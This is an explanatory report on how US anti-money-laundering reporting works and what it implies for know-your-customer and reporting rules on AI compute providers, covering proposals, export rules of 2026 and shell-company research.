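# What the record of anti-money-laundering reporting implies for customer checks and reporting on AI compute

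## How bank reporting works and what a proportionality test asks

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other firms to check their customers, keep records and report certain transactions, so that the authorities can find criminal money. Laundering means making such money look lawful. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the American rules, describes three typical stages in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*: cash from a crime enters the financial system (placement), the launderer moves it around to make it hard to trace (layering), and further transactions make it appear lawful (integration). The American rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which, despite its name, requires banks to record and report information about their customers.

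Critics say that anti-money-laundering (AML) duties cost a great deal, produce reports that mostly go unread and have little measured effect on crime. Several rules and proposals would nevertheless place similar duties on companies that rent out computing power for AI. Half a century of banking experience is an obvious source of evidence on how such duties work in practice.

"Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which operators link together by the thousand in data centers. The common measure of a training run's computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers can buy chips or rent time on them from a compute provider, most often a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Like a bank, a compute provider has account holders, sends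 bills and keeps some record of what each customer used, and the proposals build on that similarity.

### One customer's path through a bank

Suppose two sisters set up a company to run a restaurant and open an account for it at a US bank. The bank begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which it identifies the customer, verifies the identity and judges how risky the customer is, both at the start and for as long as the account stays open. For a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The rule in force since 2018 covers anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company and anyone who controls it, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File* (Gayed, 2026). Each sister gives her name, date of birth, address and an identifying number. Until February 2026, the bank had to repeat this check whenever the company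 opened another account. FinCEN then suspended the repeat checks, and in November it proposed to end the requirement permanently.

The bank then gives the company a risk rating. It asks what the company does and how much cash it expects to take, and uses the answers to estimate the account's normal activity. Restaurants handle a lot of cash, so this one may get a higher risk rating than a dental practice would. Software then compares the account's transactions with that estimate every day.

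After a holiday weekend, one sister deposits $14,000 in cash. The bank must now file a currency transaction report (CTR), which US law requires when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the steps in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The bank determines that it must file, often from an automated alert. It verifies the sister's identity, collects details on her and the company she is acting for, and submits the 57-field form to FinCEN electronically. If she had deposited $7,000 at each of two branches, the bank would have had to add the deposits together and file a CTR, provided it knew both were for the same company. The bank must file whether or not it suspects wrongdoing, so a CTR is not an accusation.

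Banks can exempt some business customers from these reports, but many rarely do. Representatives of large and regional banks generally told GAO that exempting a customer took more time, cost more and carried more compliance risk than filing the reports.

Over the next two weeks the company deposits $9,500, then $9,200, then $9,800. Splitting up cash to avoid a CTR is a crime known as structuring, even when the money is legal. The sisters may have had no such plan. Many people, including some bank tellers, wrongly believe the law forbids cash transactions above $10,000, according to the finance writer Patrick McKenzie in *Money laundering and AML compliance*, and an innocent run of deposits can look exactly like structuring. The software raises an alert, and an analyst in the bank's compliance department opens the file.

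The analyst has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a financial institution makes when it suspects that a transaction is linked to crime. For deposits like these, the bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. Otherwise it has no duty to file, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). The guidance is a set of answers that FinCEN and the banking agencies published in October 2025. It did not change any legal requirement, according to the credit-union regulator's copy (NCUA (2025)), and was meant to let banks concentrate on the reports that law enforcement values most.

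Analysts close most alerts without filing a report. McKenzie gives order-of-magnitude figures of tens of millions of flagged transactions, of which fewer than 5 percent require a report. If this alert requires one, the analyst writes something like an office memorandum of two to four pages about the deposits and the people behind them. The federal examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, lists five components of an effective system: spotting unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file, filing, and then watching the account in case the activity continues.

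The bank may not tell the sisters about the SAR, but it may still talk to them about the deposits. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarizes a joint statement of September 2026 in which FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that staff can ask about the source of funds. Staff can also say that suspected fraud may be the reason for a restriction or closure, so long as they reveal nothing that would show a SAR exists. The SAR could still affect the sisters, because SARs are expensive to process and mark a customer as a risk. According to McKenzie, many institutions send a retail customer a letter closing the account after a second SAR.

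Both reports go into FinCEN's database. In mid-2023, 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies had agreements that let them search it directly, and nine federal agencies could also download the data into their own systems. If a tax investigator looks into one of the sisters two years later for an unrelated reason, a search for her name and date of birth brings up both the CTR and the SAR. They include an account number, so the investigator knows which bank to ask for full records.

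Investigators mostly start with a suspect and then search the reports. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 47 percent searched CTRs as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution, and officials at many of the agencies GAO interviewed said they did not typically open cases from CTRs. In an earlier survey, for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 percent of personnel at six federal agencies said they had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

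The bank pays for every step through filing the report. Among the banks that GAO sampled for its 2020 report, due diligence cost about $15 per new account, ranging from $5 to $44, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. On average, customer due diligence took 29 percent of compliance spending, reporting took 28 percent, and training, testing and internal controls together took 18 percent. ABA Banking Journal (2020) noted that none of these banks charged customers a direct fee to recover the money, but banks did restrict access to higher-risk products and services. Taxpayers pay for storing and searching the report once FinCEN has it.

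The investigator knows whether the SAR helped, but the bank usually does not, and the sisters find out only if somebody brings a case against them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* reports that industry representatives wanted more feedback on whether their reports were useful. FinCEN often cannot give it. Law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or on what the reports contribute to a case, according to ABA Banking Journal's coverage of a 2022 GAO audit.

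### How the system grew

Congress passed the BSA in 1970 after hearings on secret foreign bank accounts, insider trading and organized crime. The act required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, but it did not define "large", so the Treasury set a threshold of $10,000 in a regulation finalized in 1972. The Supreme Court upheld these rules within a few years. *Anti-Money Laundering*, by Judge and Kashyap, describes the system's expansion since then as "a largely one-way ratchet". The $10,000 threshold has never changed, and in July 2026 lawmakers of both parties were pressing FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

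The next expansion was a response to the drug trade. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made laundering a federal crime, banned structuring and required banks to set up procedures for monitoring their own compliance. A year later the Treasury began requiring banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over the day, and in 1990 it created FinCEN.

The SAR came out of the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 and replaced an older form that banks had used to refer suspected crimes to the authorities. The same law let the Treasury set minimum standards for a bank's AML program: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. GAO found that the Treasury made only minimal reductions to the CTR, which is based on a fixed sum. Having a report based on suspicion might have been a reason to cut the CTR back, but the Treasury left it in place apart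 from exemptions introduced in 1997 and 1998, which a 1994 law required.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made AML programs mandatory, extended them to more kinds of firm and added the customer identification rules that applied when the sisters opened their account. Congress also wanted the same reports used to track the proceeds of crime to help detect the financing of terrorism. The proceeds of crime come from an offense that has already happened, whereas terrorist financing may begin with legally obtained money intended for a future one.

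The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, enacted on January 1, 2021, was the first comprehensive attempt at reform. It required the Treasury to publish national priorities and to review the content of the reports and the thresholds that trigger them. The Treasury published the priorities in June 2021. The reviews were due in January 2022, but GAO found them still unfinished in mid-2024. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rewriting the program rules so that banks could focus on the highest risks (*Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal in October.

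Other countries have much the same system, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards and assesses how countries apply them. The Group of Seven industrial democracies set it up in 1989 to deal with drug money, and after 2001 it took on terrorist financing too. Judge and Kashyap describe how the United States, FATF and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund then pressed governments to adopt AML laws, and add that governments often adopted more than they put into practice. McKenzie notes that other countries have also written the American $10,000 threshold into their laws.

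### The four steps of a proportionality test

Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a state may limit a right, such as privacy, for a public goal. The court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether it is no more intrusive than it needs to be, and whether its benefits justify its burden. The test grew out of German administrative law. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights now requires proportionality of any limit on the rights it protects, and the European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test when it asks whether an interference with private life is "necessary in a democratic society". US courts do not generally apply the test by that name, but they ask some of the same questions, for instance whether a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored. The four questions are still useful for examining the American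 record because each calls for different evidence, as the cash report shows.

**Legitimate aim.** At this step, a court looks mainly at legal texts and legislative history. The CTR passes easily, because catching drug traffickers and tax evaders is plainly a legitimate aim. The wording of the aim still matters, because the later steps judge success against it. The BSA requires reports that are "highly useful" to investigators, which is a stricter standard than possible future usefulness.

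**Suitability.** A measure is suitable if it contributes something to its aim, so the relevant evidence is about results. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service gave GAO data showing that about 35 of their cases a year originated from CTRs between fiscal years 2020 and 2022. An estimated 91 percent of the agencies surveyed called CTRs important to investigations or prosecutions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies get the reports free and few of them track the results of using them. CTRs may also help indirectly, since officials told GAO that criminals who try to stay under the threshold expose themselves by doing so. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, but that count does not separate criminals from people like the sisters. Still, suitability requires only some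 contribution, and a few dozen cases a year are probably enough.

**Necessity.** The court now asks whether a less intrusive measure would serve the aim as well. An SAR requires suspicion, so a system with SARs alone would collect data on far fewer people. GAO asked agencies how they would have managed without CTRs. An estimated 64 percent could have used SARs with similar efficiency, and another 26 percent could have used them less efficiently. Those answers count against the CTR but are not conclusive, because SARs are a worse substitute for a sizable minority and some SARs exist only because the CTR does. Nobody would structure deposits if there were no cash report to evade.

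A court would also consider less intrusive versions of the same report. FinCEN already varies the reporting threshold by place. An order that runs to March 2027 requires money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more in certain zip codes near the southwest border. If a government can lower the threshold where it sees special risk, it could use the same method to raise it everywhere else. The necessity test also applies to individual fields on the form. Filers gave a person's gender on 77 percent of CTRs in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, but an estimated 60 percent of agencies rarely or never used that information.

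**Balance.** A measure can pass every earlier step and still fail here if its burdens outweigh its results. Suitability requires only that the measure produce some results, but at this step the court weighs their size against the burdens on banks and customers and the intrusion on privacy. Evidence of burdens covers what banks spend and which customers lose services. Intrusion is harder to quantify. It depends on how many law-abiding people the reports cover, how much the data reveal, who can search them and for how long. Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Investigators opened a small share of them, and until June 2024 FinCEN's policy was to keep the reports accessible indefinitely. However, a single CTR contains fairly little information about a person: an identity, an account, a sum of cash and a date.

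The result of the test depends heavily on who has to supply the evidence. Under European human rights law, the state must generally justify the interference, although courts allow governments some latitude, particularly on security. A gap in the evidence, such as the missing data on what CTRs contribute to convictions, therefore tends to weaken the government's case. But a court that defers to the legislature may treat the same gap as a reason to leave the law alone. New duties on compute providers would face such gaps at every step of the test after the first, because a measure that has never operated has no results, and its costs and side effects can only be forecast.

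## Compute rules and proposals that borrow from banking

A government that wants to know who is using AI compute can impose three duties. Identification means finding out who a customer is and who owns it. Reporting means sending information about the customer to the government. Licensing means getting the government's permission before a sale or service goes ahead. The restaurant's bank identified the sisters and reported their deposits, but it never needed permission to take their cash. The compute proposals of 2023 and 2024 likewise mostly called for identification and reporting without licensing. The US rules in force today are export controls, under which companies identify customers mainly to find out whether a sale or service needs a license.

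| Scheme | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Compute providers | A customer nears the compute that trained GPT-4 | Reports on customers who fit a "high-risk" profile |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains certain large AI models | Reports on those training runs and on suspected malicious activity |
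| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | AI developers and owners of large clusters | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly reports on the company's own activities and plans |
| Export rule, January 2026 | Exporters of certain chips to China or Macau | A license application | The buyer's KYC procedures and a list of remote users |
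| Export rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centers | More than 12,000,000 TPP of compute for companies from embargoed countries | A license application |

### Egan and Heim's proposal

In the fullest proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks on their largest AI customers. They wanted to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting them over the internet. They also wanted the government to know who was training the most capable models, because they thought future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out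 advanced chips.

Egan and Heim argued against an outright ban on Chinese customers using American clouds. A cloud company knows how much compute each customer is using and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control how the buyer uses it. They also thought a ban would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own supply.

The checks would begin at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time. Providers could apply this threshold using their own billing records. They charge by the hour for each chip, so multiplying the hours by the chip's speed gives the most FLOP a customer could have performed. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access. Egan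 and Heim thought customers would rarely reach the threshold unexpectedly, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

The total is only a rough guide to the size of any one model, because developers also run many experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times as much compute in total as in the training run itself. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since better training methods could let a smaller run produce an equally capable model.

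The identity checks would go further than those the sisters went through. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, governing documents and tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would collect full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN, with the same 25 percent threshold that the sisters' bank applied. The provider would check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone subletting it from the customer.

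Egan and Heim thought the identity data would be easy to get, because companies already have it for their banks. The stated purpose would be harder to check. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim did not want providers to inspect code or data in any case. They suggested that providers use what they already know from the order, such as the number of chips and how they are networked, which tends to differ between training a model and running one.

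Providers would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Department of Commerce. The government would define the profiles, and Egan and Heim listed what they might include. Some items require only a lookup, such as whether the customer is on the US sanctions list or the Entity List of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions, or has an address in a country that FATF considers high-risk. For others, a provider would have to judge whether an owner or board had "significant ties" to a country of concern, whether the source of the customer's money was unclear, or whether an unusually large amount of data flowed to and from such a country.

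The items that require judgment would put a cloud company's analyst in much the same position as a bank analyst deciding whether to file an SAR. But the list also includes any request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. That item would often flag the leading American AI companies, which have tended to use more compute for each new generation of models. A report on one of them would warn the government of an advance in AI without implying any wrongdoing.

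Egan and Heim based much of the design on lessons from banking, one of which was that companies may ignore reporting duties until a regulator enforces them. By their account, regulators did not enforce the BSA's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting. Egan and Heim therefore wanted "non-trivial penalties" for deliberate violations, though they proposed no amounts. They also suggested rewards for whistleblowers and a power to make providers pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules.

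Egan and Heim also expected a version of structuring, in which a developer might divide a large project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, or rent from several providers. They proposed that providers share information to recognize one customer behind several accounts. Competitors who share customer data may break antitrust law, so the government would first have to publish guidance on what it allows. Providers could also use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

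Egan and Heim were also concerned that customers could hide behind shell companies. They hoped that a federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to begin in January 2024, would make this harder. They also suggested that a government team could investigate customers itself because there would be so few. In the longer term they wanted an international body like FATF, because strict American rules on their own might drive customers to countries with weaker ones.

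The cost of the banking rules was another reason for caution. Egan and Heim cited an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They argued that a compute scheme would be much less burdensome because it would affect only a few customers of a few providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle. The customers could afford it, since training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use far more or far less compute than the threshold.

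This is a plausible forecast for the first years of such a scheme, but Egan and Heim did not estimate what the checks would cost a provider. They expected the number of developers above the threshold to grow, since training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. Providers would also need to examine some customers below the threshold from the start, because otherwise they could not detect a developer who had split a project between several small accounts.

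Egan and Heim drew lessons from banking about getting companies to comply and making evasion harder. They did not examine how often investigators used banks' reports or what resulted from them. Their scheme also did not cover companies that train models on their own chips, because those companies have no provider to check them. They suggested that such companies might keep records on themselves, and left the question to further research.

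### The Commerce Department's proposals of 2024

The Department of Commerce proposed rules for rented compute and for developers' own compute in separate documents. In January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the one on rented compute, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required US cloud providers that rent out processors, storage or networks ("infrastructure as a service") to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Unlike Egan and Heim's checks, the rule had no compute threshold, so it would have applied to a foreign student renting one small server as well as to an AI company. Americans would probably have had to show some identification too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking.

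In January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to write customer identification rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a concern about foreign developers. The proposal implemented the first order and parts of the second, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

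The requirement to report training runs came from Biden's order. A cloud company would have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that might be capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and rent it to their own customers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, the American provider would have had to report suspected malicious activity through a reseller and take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew, or should have known, that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

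BIS asked for comments on details it had left open, including the minimum standard for verifying an identity and the records providers would have to keep. It also asked about the procedure for "special measures", which would let the secretary of commerce restrict accounts from particular countries or people. Providers that broke the rules would have faced civil or criminal penalties, because the 2021 order relied on the president's emergency economic powers.

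The comment period ended on April 29, 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024). The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, expressed "grave concerns" about the rule. It expected the rule to harm a wide range of internet companies, users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information, and ultimately US national security.

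The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American clouds. But its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. In a proportionality test, that objection is about suitability, while the i2Coalition's complaint about companies and privacy is mainly about balance.

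In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University called the customer checks an important step despite their limitations. They wanted BIS to explain the provisions on reporting AI training more clearly, and to hold them back until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The case for waiting is fairly strong, because a foreign developer who wants to hide a training run from the US government could rent from a cloud company in another country. The American company would then lose the customer, and the government would learn nothing about the run.

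On September 11, 2024, BIS published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a proposal that would have made developers and cluster owners report on themselves. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds. A developer would have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The owner of a cluster would have had to report it if its network ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster and its chips could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would reach the 10^26 operations in the model threshold in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

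Companies would have reported to BIS every quarter, including their plans for the next six months, and BIS would have followed up with questions. A covered company with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal applied to US persons and relied on both the Defense Production Act and Biden's order. BIS argued that the information was vital to ensuring that the AI systems were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse.

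This rule required reporting but no customer identification. Like the CTR, it had a fixed numerical trigger and did not depend on suspicion. But a bank files a CTR about somebody else, often with little idea of where the cash came from. A developer knows what it is training, so its report could be much more informative than one from its cloud company. However, the government has to rely on the developer's honesty unless it can compare the report with a provider's records.

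Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the September 2024 proposal and for the AI training reports in the January 2024 proposal. The customer identification duty came from an order Trump signed in 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

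Since then, BIS has dealt with customer checks through its control over chip exports. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would deny licenses to sell certain chips, including the Nvidia H200, to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet a set of conditions, some of which concern the people who will use the chips remotely.

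Suppose an American company wants to sell H200s to a data center operator in Shanghai. The operator must have KYC procedures that keep prohibited users, such as military and intelligence bodies, from using the chips remotely. The exporter obtains a description of these procedures and submits it to BIS, along with a list of intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. A Shanghai operator's list is likely to include most of its cloud customers.

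If the operator rents out its compute, the exporter must also verify that the operator will not share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. If the exporter does not provide the certifications, its application faces the earlier presumption of denial.

The rule combines identification, reporting and licensing, but divides the work differently from banking. The foreign buyer identifies the users, the American exporter passes the information on, and BIS decides whether the sale can go ahead. The exporter has a strong reason to complete the paperwork, even without a fine, because it could otherwise lose the sale. But neither the exporter nor the buyer has a strong reason to look for facts that might count against the application, since both want the license.

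BIS intends to check "routinely" that the certifications are accurate, using any method it considers appropriate. The rule is much stricter about the chips. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The rule does not require an independent check of the list of users or set a timetable for updating the list after the chips arrive.

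BIS expected the change to bring 100 more license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly include the work of identifying remote users. Export control law exempted BIS from inviting public comments before issuing the rule, so BIS did not have to analyze the effect on small businesses.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

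The January rule covered chips going to China, but Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them without a license.

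BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exception. An interim final rule applies at once, while the agency is still taking comments. This rule requires a license for sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will supply significant compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides on applications case by case. According to its announcement, BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

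"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold equals 1.5 × 10^18 eight-bit operations per second, or about 760 H200 chips, which is less than a sixtieth of the cluster size in the September 2024 proposal. At full speed, that many chips would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule can therefore apply to supplying compute to companies that are far from training a leading model, and it covers running models as well as training them.

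Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because the rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites with network connections that let them pool capacity, divide up jobs and copy data as if they were a single facility. The sisters' bank similarly had to add up deposits at different branches. But a bank does not have to add deposits that a customer makes at another bank, and the data center rule appears to have the same gap. A Chinese company could rent 500 chips from each of two unconnected operators without taking either over the threshold.

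The "knowledge" standard resembles the one for SARs. In export law, a person has knowledge of something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and regulators can infer this awareness from the person deliberately avoiding the facts. A chip exporter therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who a data center's customers are.

The rule creates an identification duty in the same indirect way. According to BIS's summary, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with the rule, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the countries concerned. Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, the summary does not set an ownership percentage or list the documents to collect. A data center mainly needs to know where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters,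 whereas the bank needed the names of the people behind the restaurant company.

BIS's summary mentions a reporting requirement only once. The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to others. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports concern American companies' data centers. For Chinese customers, the government's main source of information would be the license applications. An operator that turns Chinese customers away, or stays below 12,000,000 TPP, does not need this license, so it files no application. A bank, in contrast, may have to file an SAR about a customer because it has refused a transaction.

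The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts to supply significant compute to companies from the countries concerned, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers, because BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. Violating export controls can lead to fines and prison sentences. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

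Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for companies to raise. It also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers "contestable".

Other export rules require companies to look into ownership. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company itself is located. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, which advises them to identify a customer's parent company and headquarters before shipping anything.

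A broader rule from September 2025 extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. According to Mayer Brown (2025), BIS described an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a transaction. BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

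### Bills and foreign laws

The November rule controls remote access through the chips, and BIS still does not treat renting out compute as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. BIS could require licenses for remote use of controlled chips and penalize violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to what many people saw as a "cloud loophole" in BIS's powers. The rules BIS wrote under the act would determine how far providers had to identify or report their customers.

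California came closer to enacting a law like the one Egan and Heim proposed. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. One section would have required operators of computing clusters to collect identifying information and a business purpose from any customer who used enough compute to train one of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

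When Egan and Heim surveyed foreign laws in 2023, the European Union's draft AI Act had no requirements based on compute. The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires a developer to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's September 2024 proposal. As in that proposal, the developer reports on itself, and the act does not require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

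## Identity checks and the problem of hidden owners

Most of the compute rules and proposals would require a company to identify its customers. A passport check can show that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. A certificate of incorporation shows that a company exists and which government registered it. Neither document shows who controls the company or what the customer intends to do.

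Suppose the sisters' uncle had paid for the restaurant, taken most of the profits and made the important decisions, but kept his name off the papers. The bank would have checked the documents of two real people and recorded the wrong owners, and it would probably still have complied with the law. The US rule requires a bank to verify the identity of the owners the customer names, but the bank can accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it knows of a reason to doubt it.

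Intentions are even harder to check, since someone planning a first crime has no record to find. Identifying customers is still useful because a company can compare their names with sanctions lists and investigators know whom to look for if something goes wrong, but neither works if the name belongs to a stand-in.

### The shell-company experiments

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, such as holding assets. Setting one up can take a few hours and cost a few hundred dollars. An investigator who traces money to one may get no further. In 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean arms bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

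FATF's standards require governments to make sure the authorities can find a company's beneficial owner. In practice this depends heavily on the firms that set up companies for clients, because they deal with the client directly. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe how they tested whether these firms ask for identification. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a company, stressed confidentiality, and in nearly all versions asked which identity documents the firm would need. They ran two experiments, one covering 1,722 American firms and the other covering the rest of the world plus 63 American firms.

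The researchers assigned versions of the email at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the email and not the kind of firm. In the baseline version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

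A firm met the standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the replies, 48 percent did not meet the standard, and 22 percent required no identification at all. One American firm told the client to "provide the name you want for your new company, that's it." The table shows the main results outside the American experiment, as percentages of emails sent.

| Version of the email | No ID required | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
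|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Warning of penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offer of extra payment | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

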